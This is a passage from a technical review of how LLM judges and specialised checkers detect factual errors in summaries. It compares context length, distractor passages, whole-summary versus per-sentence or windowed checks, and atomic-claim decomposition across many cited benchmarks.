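*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) provides the most direct evidence that longer input itself reduces performance. It tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding, in cases where they could retrieve all the relevant information perfectly. Performance still fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even when the added text was only whitespace or was masked so that the models couldn't attend to it. Masking the text left the distance between the evidence and the question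 unchanged.

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) disputes that masking isolates the effect of length. Liu hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in filler and asked small open models for the code. With visible filler made of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence, Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed between 96% and 100% accurate up to 32,000 tokens. When Liu masked the same filler at that length, accuracy fell to about 50%. Masking leaves long gaps between positions, and such gaps never occur in training, so they may cause the loss of accuracy attributed to length.

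Liu explains the result by the way a model divides its attention. The share that goes to the evidence is

$$a^* = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + \sum_{j} e^{s_j}}$$

where *s*\* is the attention score of the evidence and the *s<sub>j</sub>* are the scores of everything else in the input. Suppose that the evidence scores 10. A thousand unrelated tokens that score 0 would leave it 96% of the attention, and 30,000 would leave 42%. Ten close copies that score 9.5 would leave it only 14%. Across about 126,000 trials, a measure based on this share explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the models' losses, while a measure of length explained at most 8%. Liu didn't manipulate attention directly, so the link is a correlation.

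However, finding a code is much easier than checking a claim. On multiple-choice exam questions, the same small model scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral text, 53.9% with the filler masked and 36.0% with whitespace, so whitespace is evidently not a harmless filler. The llama article was ordinary visible text, but it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by up to 30 points on FEVEROUS, where a verdict can require several sentences of evidence. Added length probably does little harm when a model only has to look up one fact, and more when it has to combine facts and judge a claim.

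One possible remedy, which *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* recommends, is to have the model repeat the evidence before it answers. But when Kumar and colleagues tried a related step, having their factual-consistency judge restate the source first, its balanced accuracy on news summaries from HaluEval fell from 70.0% to 66.5%, although the restatements were largely accurate.

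On the same summaries, showing the judge the article had raised balanced accuracy only from 68.9% to 70.0%. Kumar and colleagues attribute this small gain to document length. That seems unlikely, because the HaluEval articles that Faujdar and Kadvani tested were mostly short. Something else must make these summaries hard to judge, perhaps how closely the false ones resemble the true ones.

### Passages that resemble the evidence

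*MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of similar documents separately from the effect of length. For each of 270 questions about long documents, two or four other documents were added to the source. In one condition, the added documents covered the same topic but didn't contain the answer. In the other, they were documents of this kind chosen for different questions, so they had a similar length and style but usually a different topic. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

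| Model | Source alone | Two look-alikes | Two random | Four look-alikes | Four random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3 | 73.7 | 76.7 | 70.7 | 74.8 |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3 | 71.1 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 71.1 |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4 | 73.3 | 72.6 | 68.2 | 70.7 |

Adding four random documents roughly tripled the length of the input, to a median of about 360,000 characters, but lowered gpt-5-mini's score by only 1.5 points. Adding four look-alikes lowered it by 5.6 points. Across both amounts of text, the difference between look-alikes and random documents was statistically significant for this model (*p* = 0.016). Gemini-3.5-flash's score barely declined in any condition, and grok-4.3's fell clearly only with four look-alikes. The median input was also 6% to 11% longer with look-alikes than with random documents, which may account for a little of the difference.

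A model answering a question can take a wrong answer from a passage that resembles the relevant one, whereas a model checking a summary already has a statement and looks for support for it. The closest parallel in summary checking is a source that gives similar facts about different things, such as a report with sales figures for ten regions, where a false figure for one region may match the true figure for another. The summarized document may contain many such passages, and they can't be removed beforehand the way irrelevant search results can.

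Accuracy fell much further in Liu's experiment, but mostly because the source contradicted itself and very little because the filler resembled the evidence. When statements in the same format as the evidence replaced the neutral filler, accuracy on the secret codes fell to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 tokens and above. Some of those statements gave a different code for the same noun. If a text gives two codes for the river, even a perfect reader has to guess which is right. In shorter contexts where no statement contradicted the evidence, accuracy stayed between 97% and 100%.

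Kumar and colleagues had a judge check sentences from news summaries in FRANK, using either the article alone or the article and a correct summary written by a person. Adding the human summary, which resembles the text under review more closely than the article does, lowered balanced accuracy from 76.9% to 61.8%. The judge found slightly more of the errors, 93% instead of 84%, but wrongly flagged 70% of the correct sentences instead of 31%. Kumar and colleagues suggest that it compared the text under review with the human summary and treated anything the human summary left out as unsupported.

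### From an excerpt to a whole paper

*PRISMM-Bench* (Selch, Hou and colleagues, 2025) contains 384 inconsistencies that peer reviewers found in scientific papers, such as a figure that contradicts the text. Models had to choose the right description of each inconsistency from four options, given either the relevant excerpts, the full pages that contained them, or the whole paper.

| Model | Excerpts | Full pages | Whole paper |
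|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 54.7% | 39.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 63.8% | 58.1% | 46.9% |

Without the paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro still chose correctly 37.8% of the time by exploiting patterns in the options. Giving it the whole paper added only 2 points, while giving it the excerpts added 28.

The drop is too large to attribute to length alone. Selch and colleagues showed the models each paper as five images, each containing several shrunken pages, so small print may have been hard to read. With the whole paper, the models also had to find the relevant passages themselves. In a small test with answers in ordinary language, eight researchers' accuracy also fell, from 77.5% with excerpts to 65.0% when they had to search the original document, but the difference was only five answers out of 40 and could be chance.

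These models were also looking for a conflict within one document, in text and images, and had no separate summary to check. The closest equivalent in summary checking is a judge that has to find the relevant passage before comparing it with the summary. Most of the loss in accuracy seems to have come from finding the passage, and retrieving it first would help whether or not length itself is harmful.

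### What a shortened source leaves out

A shorter source helps only if it still contains the evidence. Kumar and colleagues kept the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the source on average. Their judge found 90.8% of the marked errors, down from 92.7% with the full source, and false alarms rose slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. When the researchers instead removed those sentences and kept the rest, false alarms nearly tripled because, as expected, the judge treated true statements as unsupported.

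Simply truncating a source can harm error detection much more than carefully selecting passages from it. In *Fast and Faithful*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) built a classifier that reads up to 32,000 tokens and marks the unsupported words in a generated answer. They tested it on 337 answers about documents that averaged 17,500 tokens, after inserting errors into half of the answers. The classifier had a recall of 0.55 and an F1 score of 0.50. A model limited to 8,000 tokens, which received a truncated input in 95% of cases, had a recall of 0.06 and an F1 score of 0.10. The longer model's scores imply that about 54% of its flags were false alarms.

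Liu and colleagues attribute the low recall to evidence missing from the shorter model's input. That explanation is incomplete, because missing evidence should mainly cause false alarms, as it did for Kumar and colleagues' judge. The answer comes after the source in the input, so if the program cut off the end, it would have removed the answer and left the model with nothing to flag. Liu and colleagues don't specify which part they cut.

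The comparison also leaves out the obvious alternative of splitting the document into chunks that the shorter model can read. Liu and colleagues argue that chunks fail when evidence spans several sections, but they didn't test this. On RAGTruth's short documents, the longer model did slightly worse than an existing one with an 8,000-token limit (a whole-answer F1 of 77.0% against 79.2%). And a model that accepts 32,000 tokens may not use them all. In a separate test, the underlying encoder could reliably use a word from up to about 2,000 tokens away, but became unreliable at 4,000 or more.

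A longer context can also make a system answer questions that it should decline, an error that resembles spurious entailment. In *MemoryDocDataSet* (2026), a benchmark of questions about conversations and long documents, raising the context limit from 4,096 to 60,000 tokens barely changed the F1 score of the answers (0.317 to 0.323). But the system's accuracy at recognizing questions it should decline fell from 93.8% to 84.4%.

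Some claims can't be checked from any selection of passages. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) tested 11 long-context models on claims about whole novels. Most of the claims can be checked only by connecting events across the book. All 11 models struggled, while people who had read the books found the task very easy. Some of the models had near-perfect scores on tests that hide a single fact in a long text, so a high score on those tests is weak evidence that a judge can check a summary of a book.

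Newer models lose less accuracy as documents get longer. In *WildTrace* (2026), a benchmark in which models must connect clues across long documents, most systems did best on the shortest documents. The leading ones, headed by Gemini-3.1-Pro, kept much of their accuracy at every length. Several even improved from one length to the next, which suggests that the arrangement of clues in a document matters as well as its length. None of these experiments tested the strongest models of late 2026, so the size of the effect on them is unknown.

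## LLM judges given one sentence or the whole summary

The direct test of sentence-level against summary-level checking is to give an LLM judge the same source and vary how much generated text it has to assess. Most of the evidence comes from models released in 2023 and 2024, which are now several generations old.

### Three prompts

An LLM judge can check the three-sentence summary of the Harwick library article in three ways:

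- *One verdict.* The judge receives the article and the whole summary, and answers once.
- *Separate sentences.* The judge receives the article with a single summary sentence, in three separate calls.
- *Labels in one call.* The judge receives the article and the whole summary, but has to give a verdict on each sentence.

The last two both check one sentence at a time, but they differ in how much of the summary the judge can use to interpret it. If the second summary sentence were "It should reopen in July", a judge with the whole summary could tell that "it" is the library, but one with only that sentence would have to guess.

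Whole-summary verdicts like those in *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization* are still used. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) gets them from GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but also has the models give a reason and quote the first unsupported passage they find. One passage is enough to flag a summary, but it doesn't show how many errors there are.

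### Whole summaries or separate sentences

Tang and colleagues compared these two prompts using the same six judges and the same summaries. They had five LLMs summarize 50 interviews and 50 city council meetings, with three topics for each transcript. Professional linguists labeled all 3,966 sentences in the 1,479 summaries. The prompts are almost identical, except that one refers to a sentence and the other to a summary in which all the information must be supported. When a judge checked sentences separately, a summary failed if any of its sentences failed.

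The table gives balanced accuracy on summaries in the test set, in percent.

| Judge and prompt | Interviews, main topics | Interviews, marginal topics | Meetings, main topics | Meetings, marginal topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one verdict | 58.2 | 68.5 | 56.6 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, separate sentences | 63.7 | 78.9 | 74.7 | 83.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, one verdict | 55.0 | 71.2 | 51.5 | 59.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, separate sentences | 59.6 | 65.8 | 63.2 | 65.7 |

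GPT-4 averaged 75.1% when it judged each sentence separately and 65.8% when it gave one verdict on the whole summary. The other four judges, open models from the Vicuna and WizardLM families, averaged 54.6% and 50.6%, close to guessing in both cases.

Tang and colleagues conclude that all the models do worse when they give one verdict on a whole summary than when they judge each sentence. That holds in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception is GPT-3.5 Turbo, which did 5.4 points better with whole summaries on marginal interview topics, but that comparison covers only about 50 test summaries, so the difference could easily be chance. GPT-4's 18-point gain from judging sentence by sentence on the main topics of council meetings is too large to dismiss as chance.

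The labels may slightly favour separate sentences, because they leave out errors that span more than one sentence.

### Which mistakes the judges made

LLM judges differ sharply from the older specialised metrics in a way that balanced accuracy does not show. These are the error rates, in percent, for the main interview topics. The LLM judges checked one sentence at a time.

| Checker | Missed errors, sentences | False alarms, sentences | Missed errors, summaries | False alarms, summaries |
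|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 68.8 | 1.4 | 69.0 | 3.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.0 | 3.7 | 69.6 | 11.2 |
| AlignScore | 37.9 | 23.9 | 27.4 | 41.6 |
| SummaC-ZS | 41.8 | 26.1 | 22.8 | 51.9 |

GPT-4 missed more than two-thirds of the flawed summaries but almost never flagged a clean one. AlignScore caught nearly three-quarters of the flawed summaries but also flagged four in ten of the clean ones. AlignScore had slightly higher balanced accuracy than GPT-4 on these summaries, but GPT-4 scored higher on the other three groups. With a different threshold, the specialised metrics would raise fewer false alarms but miss more errors.

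GPT-4's low false-alarm rate helps explain why it benefited from checking sentences separately. Separate checks give an overly lenient judge more chances to flag errors while adding few false alarms. At 1.4% per sentence, false alarms add up to only about 3.7% over 2.7 sentences, close to the 3.5% that Tang and colleagues measured.

Tang and colleagues don't give separate error rates for whole-summary verdicts. But GPT-4's balanced accuracy with these verdicts was 56.6% on the main topics of council meetings, which means its miss rate and false-alarm rate add up to 86.8%. When it checked sentences separately, it missed 46% of the flawed summaries and had a false-alarm rate of 4.5%, for a total of 50.6% before rounding. Unless its false-alarm rate was higher with whole-summary verdicts, GPT-4 missed over 80% of the flawed summaries that way.

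The published error rates probably contain a mistake. For the same council meetings, GPT-4's missed-error rate is listed as 46.1% for both sentences and summaries. Its balanced accuracy on sentences implies a rate of about 61.5%, so the summary figure may have ended up in the sentence column. GPT-3.5 Turbo's figures have the same problem.

#### What the error rates mean in use

The value of a flag also depends on how common errors are. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the most accurate of the five summarizers that Tang and colleagues tested. On main interview topics, it made errors in 8.8% of sentences and 22.2% of summaries. The estimates below apply the judges' error rates from the table to its output, although those rates were measured across all five summarizers.

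Out of 1,000 such summaries, 222 would contain an error. GPT-4 would catch 69 of them and wrongly flag 27 clean summaries, so about 72% of its flags would be correct. AlignScore would catch 161 but wrongly flag 324 clean summaries, so about a third of its flags would be correct.

A flagged sentence is easier to review than a flagged summary, but errors are rarer among sentences than among summaries. In 1,000 sentences with 88 errors, GPT-4 would catch 27 errors and raise 13 false alarms. AlignScore would catch 55 but raise 218 false alarms, so a reviewer would read about five flagged sentences for each error found.

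### Labels for every sentence in one call

Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, compared asking an LLM judge for one verdict on a whole response with asking it to label every sentence in a single call. Their test set contained about 400 LLM responses to requests about a document, including questions, summaries and rewriting tasks. The published error rates imply that 62 of the responses were flawed.

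With one prompt, the judge reasons step by step and then decides whether the response is accurate. With the other, it divides the response into sentences and labels each as supported, unsupported, contradictory or needing no support. Jacovi and colleagues also tested a version of the second prompt with an instruction to be "very strict" and a few smaller changes. The table gives the results in percent, with balanced accuracy calculated from the two error rates.

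| Judge | Prompt | Missed errors | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | one verdict | 93.5 | 1.2 | 52.6 |
| GPT-4o | sentence labels | 53.2 | 11.6 | 67.6 |
| GPT-4o | sentence labels, strict | 32.3 | 17.2 | 75.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | one verdict | 95.2 | 4.1 | 50.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | sentence labels | 69.4 | 4.1 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | sentence labels, strict | 56.5 | 5.2 | 69.2 |
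| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | one verdict | 72.6 | 6.7 | 60.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | sentence labels | 46.8 | 30.8 | 61.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | sentence labels, strict | 33.9 | 35.5 | 65.3 |

GPT-4o passed 58 of the 62 flawed responses when it gave a single verdict on each, 33 when it labeled sentences, and 20 with the strict version. The other two judges also missed far fewer errors when they had to label sentences.

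Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained least because its false alarms also rose. Jacovi and colleagues chose their prompts by macro-F1, and by that measure Claude did worse with the strict sentence labels (56.0%) than with one verdict (61.9%). Macro-F1 and balanced accuracy disagree because most of the responses were accurate, so a rise in false alarms produces many wrong flags. These lower the F1 score for flawed responses, but the false-alarm rate determines only half of balanced accuracy. Two other prompts, which had Claude look for errors in parts of the response, worked better for it than either design in the table.

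The judges and responses were the same throughout, but the prompts differ in more than the unit being judged. The sentence-label prompts also require the judge to explain its labels and quote passages from the document. In the prompts' examples, the explanation and quotation come after the label, so they can't inform it, though they might influence how the judge labels later sentences.

#### How much depends on wording

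For GPT-4o, about a third of the improvement came only with the strict version, so wording can shift a judge's verdicts even when the unit stays the same. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a later version of the benchmark, gives a clearer example. It tested GPT-5 on 320 responses with the earlier judging prompt and a slightly modified one, and scored one verdict per response with each prompt.

The published precision and recall imply that GPT-5 missed 72% of the flawed responses with the old prompt and 32% with the new one. Its false-alarm rate rose from 7% to 27%, and its balanced accuracy rose from 60% to 70%. This gain in balanced accuracy is as large as GPT-4's average gain from checking sentences separately in Tang and colleagues' test. So when a whole-summary judge misses most errors, it may be partly because the judge is too lenient, and a stricter instruction might help without splitting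 the summary into sentences.

#### FineSurE

*FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar prompt designed for summaries. The judge receives the source and the whole summary, then assigns each summary sentence to one of nine categories (seven types of factual error, "other error" and "no error") and gives a short reason. The faithfulness score is the share of summary sentences with no error.

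Song and colleagues tried several additions to a basic question. For checking facts, they recommend step-by-step instructions, the list of categories and a request for reasoning, but not the requirement to quote evidence from the source.

GPT-3.5 Turbo labeled the sentences of FRANK's news summaries with a balanced accuracy of 78.8%. GPT-4 Turbo scored 86.4%, GPT-4o 91.8%, and the open model Llama 3 70B 92.0%. A judge can therefore label sentences well without a separate call for each one, but Song and colleagues didn't run the same judges on isolated sentences. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored much lower on Tang and colleagues' dialogue sentences, at 56% to 69%, but the difference could come from the summaries as much as from the prompt.

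Song and colleagues used GPT-4 to score summaries with FineSurE, which labels each sentence, and G-Eval, which rates the whole summary on a scale. The Pearson correlation with human scores was 0.833 for FineSurE and 0.841 for G-Eval, and the Spearman correlations were 0.839 and 0.834. FineSurE had no overall advantage, even though the human score was the percentage of sentences without errors, which is exactly what FineSurE estimates. This suggests that labeling sentences shows where the errors are but doesn't necessarily improve the overall score. However, the two methods' prompts and types of answer differ too much for this to be a controlled test of judging by sentence against judging the whole summary.

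A long structured answer can also fail in ways that a single yes or no can't. Some models returned meaningless text, broke the required format or labeled only a few of the sentences. GPT-4o followed the prompt in 98.1% of cases and GPT-3.5 Turbo in 93.1%, but the small model Phi-2 did so in only 50.4%. Song and colleagues excluded these failures when calculating accuracy, so their results overstate how useful the weaker models would be in practice.

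The models are less reliable at identifying the type of error than at deciding whether there is one. GPT-4 Turbo chose the right type 42.2% of the time on average, and GPT-4o 52.6%, compared with 14.3% for random guessing.

### Windows of about 30 words

An LLM judge can also check a few sentences at a time. Xu, Su and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Identifying Factual Inconsistencies in Summaries* with a prompt called FacTax, which describes five types of error and has the judge consider which are present. A summary passes if the judge finds none. The windowed variant, FacTax-WD, divides the summary into passages of roughly 30 words, checks each in a separate call and passes the summary only if every passage passes.

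Xu and colleagues ran both variants with the same version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and averaged three runs. The first three rows of the table give balanced accuracy in percent. The last two give Pearson correlation with human scores, because those summaries have graded labels.

| Summaries | Average length (words) | Whole summary | 30-word windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM news | 36–65 | 69.0 | 68.9 |
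| XSum news | 22–36 | 72.2 | 69.8 |
| Dialogues | 44 | 62.8 | 64.2 |
| Government reports | 397 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Stories | 377 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

The largest gain, 0.08, is for government reports, whose summaries fill about 13 windows. With 204 summaries, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.06, so even this gain is uncertain. The gain for stories is much too small to distinguish from chance with only 60 summaries.

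Windows raised balanced accuracy by 2.0 to 6.9 points on all four datasets behind the CNN/DM average, but the average barely changed. A mean of the four scores would have risen by at least 2.0 points, so Xu and colleagues presumably pooled the summaries before calculating it. The loss on XSum is hard to attribute to the windows, because many of those summaries fit into one window and the judge would have received the same text either way.

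The case for windows is clearer when accuracy is broken down by summary length. With the whole-summary prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo passed flawed summaries more often as they got longer, and windows reduced this problem. Xu and colleagues recommend windows for summaries of more than about 100 tokens and the ordinary prompt for shorter ones.

A stronger model may need windows less. With the whole-summary prompt, switching to GPT-4o raised the average over the five kinds of summary by 3.8 points, twice the 1.9 points that GPT-3.5 Turbo gained from windows. On government reports, GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.47 without windows, nearly the same as GPT-3.5 Turbo's 0.48 with them. Xu and colleagues didn't report GPT-4o's results with windows, so it isn't clear whether the two improvements would add up.

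#### Why one sentence can be too short

Xu and colleagues chose a window of 30 words after preliminary experiments showed that smaller windows did not always work better. Single-sentence windows often contained a pronoun that referred to something outside the window. The judge then rejected correct sentences because the window didn't show what they were about. Pronouns in the source cause the same kind of problem when a checker receives one source sentence at a time.

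Tang and colleagues found no such problem. In an initial study, it made no difference whether the judge also saw the preceding summary sentences, so they used isolated sentences for simplicity. Neither group published figures for these early tests. The two findings would be compatible if pronouns cause trouble mainly in longer summaries, since the summaries in Tang and colleagues' dataset average fewer than three sentences.

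An LLM judge that labels every sentence of a summary in one call may have an advantage over one that sees each sentence separately, because it can use the rest of the summary to work out what a pronoun refers to. But Tang and colleagues didn't test labeling in one call, and Jacovi and colleagues didn't test separate sentences, so their results don't show which works better.

### Listing every error

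Asking a judge for a more detailed answer may also help it do better, even if the text it receives is no shorter. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues tested this in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B. The judges always received the whole summary. They either decided whether it was consistent or described every error they could find, and were prompted to reason step by step in both cases.

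The benchmark contains 1,405 short news summaries with 2,131 errors. To compare the two prompts, Peisakhovsky and colleagues counted a summary as flagged if the judge listed at least one error. Asking the judge to list errors caught more of the flawed summaries than asking a yes-or-no question, and achieved a higher F1 score despite lower precision. The researchers suggest that having to find every error makes the model analyse the summary more thoroughly.

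This comparison keeps the judge, the summaries and the length of the text the same, so shorter text can't explain the difference. Some of the improvement in Jacovi and colleagues' test may also have come from requiring a more detailed answer.

However, the F1 scores may exaggerate the benefit, because 80% of the summaries in the benchmark contain errors, and a checker that flagged every summary would score 0.89. The extra false alarms would matter much more where only a fifth of summaries contain errors, as with GPT-3.5 Turbo's interview summaries.

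Asking the yes-or-no question first didn't help. When each judge listed errors only in summaries it had already marked as inconsistent, average recall for individual errors fell from 0.57 to 0.42. Precision rose from 0.64 to 0.76, but the F1 score fell from 0.60 to 0.54. Even a perfect filter would have raised F1 only to 0.63, because the judges still missed many errors in summaries correctly marked as inconsistent.

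Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best judge at describing individual errors, with an F1 score of 0.67. The errors all four judges missed most often were true statements that the source doesn't contain. When annotators replaced some of these statements with similar but false ones, GPT-4o caught 88.1% of the false ones. The judge's own knowledge therefore seems to make true additions look supported, and there is no obvious reason splitting the summary would prevent that.

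The judges also flagged details that the summary had left out, although their instructions were to check only what the summary contains. The benchmark may also be biased toward errors that this kind of prompt is good at finding, because GPT-4o proposed about a quarter of its errors, which people then checked.

### Newer models and cost

Studies of newer judges often use a single design. Oukelmoun and colleagues describe one practical obstacle. The benchmarks they used in 2026 have labels only for whole responses, so they couldn't score HallDetect's verdicts on individual claims. Such labels are enough to compare error flags for whole summaries, but testing whether a judge flagged the right sentence requires finer labels.

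The number of tokens each design uses is easier to estimate. Suppose a source has 5,000 tokens and its 15-sentence summary has 500. The table does not count the instructions and assumes 85 tokens of output for each verdict with a short explanation. That is about the average in *HalluJudge* (2026), which used Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 to check comments on computer code.

| Prompt | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens |
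|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 1 | 5,500 | 85 |
| Labels in one call | 1 | 5,500 | 1,300 |
| 30-word windows | 13 | 65,500 | 1,100 |
| Separate sentences | 15 | 75,500 | 1,300 |

Judging each sentence separately takes almost 14 times as much input as the designs with one call, because the judge rereads the source for every sentence. Some providers charge less for input that repeats across calls, which would narrow the gap in cost. The gap is also much smaller for short summaries. Checking all of Tang and colleagues' summaries once takes 3,966 calls with separate sentences, about 2.7 times the 1,479 calls needed with one verdict per summary.

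Having a model reason more before giving a single verdict can cost as much as splitting a short summary into sentences. In *HalluJudge*'s tests, a direct verdict cost an average of $0.009 with Gemini 3 and $0.004 with GPT-5.1. The most accurate prompt, which had the model explore several lines of reasoning, added $0.005 for Gemini 3 and $0.007 for GPT-5.1, making each GPT-5.1 verdict about 2.75 times as expensive. The direct prompt was the second most accurate with GPT-5.1.

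## Units smaller than a sentence

In most tests, splitting sentences into smaller parts to check them barely changes accuracy, or lowers it, and takes two to four times as many resources. The reason to try it is that a sentence can contain several facts, so the argument for checking sentences separately might also apply to their parts.

### Extracting atomic claims

This invented summary sentence about the Harwick library has one wrong detail, because the van comes only on Tuesdays:

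> The Harwick library will close on 3 March for roof repairs, and until it reopens people can borrow books from a van in the market square every day.

It contains at least five atomic claims:

1. The Harwick library will close on 3 March.
2. The Harwick library will close for roof repairs.
3. Until the Harwick library reopens, people can borrow books from a van.
4. The van will be in the market square.
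5. The van will lend books every day.

Only the fifth claim is wrong. When each claim is judged separately, the four correct ones can't outweigh the error, and a reviewer can see that the mistake is in how often the van comes. In an error analysis, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that checkers repeatedly accepted statements on partial evidence when the splitting step had left several parts together.

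The third claim names the library where the sentence had "it". Rewriting a claim so that a reader can understand it on its own is called decontextualisation. The last two claims also need decontextualisation, since "the van" could be any van.

Splitting a sentence into claims can also hide an error. If a sentence said that the library will close because a van is coming, the claims "the library will close" and "a van is coming" would both pass, and the false cause would go unchecked.

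Most current systems prompt an LLM with instructions and a few examples to extract the claims. *FIZZ* first replaces pronouns with names in both the article and the summary, then has a small LLM, Orca-2, split each summary sentence. An entailment model then discards any claim that the summary itself doesn't support. This filter is necessary because LLMs sometimes add material that isn't in the text. One extracted the claim "The mass is a noun" from a sentence about a mass of land rising out of the sea.

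In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) group extraction errors into omitted context, vague wording, excessive splitting and changed meaning. In one example, the original text falsely credited Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal with founding the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. The extracted claims stated that the two men had not founded these institutions, which is true, so a checker would have approved the false sentence.

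Extraction may have become more reliable since then. *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers to veterinary questions, reports a manual review of 120 extractions. Eleven had problems, mostly minor, and none added or omitted facts. Correcting the faulty extractions barely changed the final scores.

### The effect on accuracy

*MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a small checker of the same name, tested sentence splitting on ten datasets of statements paired with source documents. Most of the statements are sentences written by language models. An LLM split each sentence into atomic claims, usually two to four, and a sentence passed only if all its claims did. One dataset already consisted of atomic claims, so its scores didn't change. The table gives average balanced accuracy in percent.

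| Checker | Whole sentences | Atomic claims | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3 | 75.6 | +0.3 |
| MiniCheck, largest version | 74.7 | 73.3 | −1.4 |
| AlignScore | 70.4 | 71.5 | +1.1 |
| SummaC-ZS | 67.9 | 69.1 | +1.2 |
| QAFactEval | 66.5 | 64.6 | −1.9 |
| SummaC-Conv | 62.1 | 58.8 | −3.3 |

GPT-4's average combines larger gains and losses on individual datasets. Its accuracy rose by 5.6 points on one set of answers to search queries and by 3.4 on CNN/DM news summaries, but fell by 2.8 on Wikipedia claims and 2.2 on XSum news summaries. Splitting raised the cost of running GPT-4 on the benchmark from $107 to $212.

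The gains for AlignScore and SummaC-ZS come almost entirely from CNN/DM, where their accuracy rose by 13.2 and 11.3 points. Both had done little better than guessing on that dataset when they checked whole sentences with a fixed threshold of 0.5. Requiring every claim to pass makes a checker stricter, and a higher threshold can do the same without splitting sentences. When the researchers left the sentences whole and tuned the thresholds on validation data, AlignScore's average over the ten datasets rose to 72.2% and SummaC-ZS's to 70.4%. Both averages are higher than those with atomic claims, though tuning requires labeled examples.

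Splitting sentences may not have helped MiniCheck because the model had probably already learned in training to check each fact within a sentence. For part of the training data, GPT-4 wrote documents in which each fact of a claim depended on two sentences, then wrote versions without one of those sentences, leaving one fact unsupported. Training on these examples and a second set built from real documents raised the largest version's average from 59.9% to 74.7%.

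In the same paper, decontextualisation made no difference to GPT-4's performance, although it changed between 11% and 57% of the sentences in the seven datasets where context mattered. The specialised checkers' scores stayed level or fell by up to 1.4 points. *MiniCheck* suggests that models can often guess what a pronoun refers to when they have the right document, but that rewriting sentences still matters when a system has to search for evidence.

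#### Why two tests on news summaries disagree

Glover and colleagues found that checking was less accurate with units smaller than a sentence. They divided sentences into short statements using software that identifies who did what to whom. They tested the VitaminC model and two RoBERTa models, using either single article sentences or the top-K context as the source. Average balanced accuracy fell in all six combinations of model and context, by 0.6 to 3.7 points. The largest drop, from 75.1% to 71.4%, was for the VitaminC model with single article sentences.

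*FIZZ* reports an average balanced accuracy of 71.0% on CNN/DM and XSum summaries with atomic claims and 64.7% without them. The results probably disagree partly because the scores were combined differently. FIZZ takes the lowest score of any claim, whereas Glover and colleagues averaged the scores within each sentence and then across sentences, which dilutes a single wrong detail. Their largest loss, from 89.9% to 77.0%, was on FactCC's dataset, where nearly every text is one sentence and all the averaging happens within it.

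FIZZ's gain also depends on the steps around the splitting:

- *The extraction model.* With claims from the LLM Zephyr instead of Orca-2, accuracy was 65.2%, about the same as without atomic claims. The researchers compared five models on the same benchmark, so the 71.0% for the best one may be slightly optimistic.
- *The filter.* Without it, accuracy fell to 67.4%.
- *Pronouns.* In a version without the wider source windows, atomic claims scored 64.8% when pronouns stayed in both texts and 69.2% when the system replaced them in both. Pronouns probably matter more to FIZZ than to GPT-4 because FIZZ starts with single source sentences.
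- *Source context.* The wider windows themselves added 1.7 points.

Taking the lowest score also lets false alarms accumulate within a single sentence, because each extracted claim is another chance for one. FIZZ's entailment model accepted one correct summary sentence as a whole, but gave the extracted claim "The tweet was about a rocket landing" a score of 0.33. The claim had passed the filter, and its score alone was enough to reject the summary.

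### When splitting helps and when it hurts

Hu and colleagues explain these mixed results as a trade-off. Splitting gives the checker easier questions, but adds errors from extracting the claims and from searching for evidence on each one. They write the change in accuracy as

$$\Delta A = A(k_d)(1-E) - A(k_o)(1-e_r)$$

Here *A*(*k*) is the checker's accuracy on text of complexity *k*. The original text has complexity *k<sub>o</sub>*, and the extracted claims have complexity *k<sub>d</sub>*. *E* is the combined error from extraction and repeated searches, and *e<sub>r</sub>* is the error from a single search.

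Suppose that *E* is 10% and *e<sub>r</sub>* is 2%. A weak checker that is 65% accurate on the original text and 85% on simple claims would improve from about 64% to 77%. A strong checker that is 88% accurate on the original text and 90% on simple claims would fall from about 86% to 81%. Hu and colleagues didn't measure the two error terms, so the formula offers an explanation but isn't fitted to their data. It also leaves out how the checker's mistakes accumulate over several claims, and including them would make splitting look worse.

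Their experiments used three extraction methods, taken from FActScore, VeriScore and WiCE, a dataset of Wikipedia claims. FActScore's method produces the most claims, while VeriScore's keeps only claims that a checker could verify. On WiCE, the FActScore method raised AlignScore's balanced accuracy from 54.8% to 56.9% but lowered that of a larger MiniCheck model from 80.0% to 71.1%. With a few hundred claims, the standard errors are two to three points, so MiniCheck's drop is much better established than AlignScore's gain.

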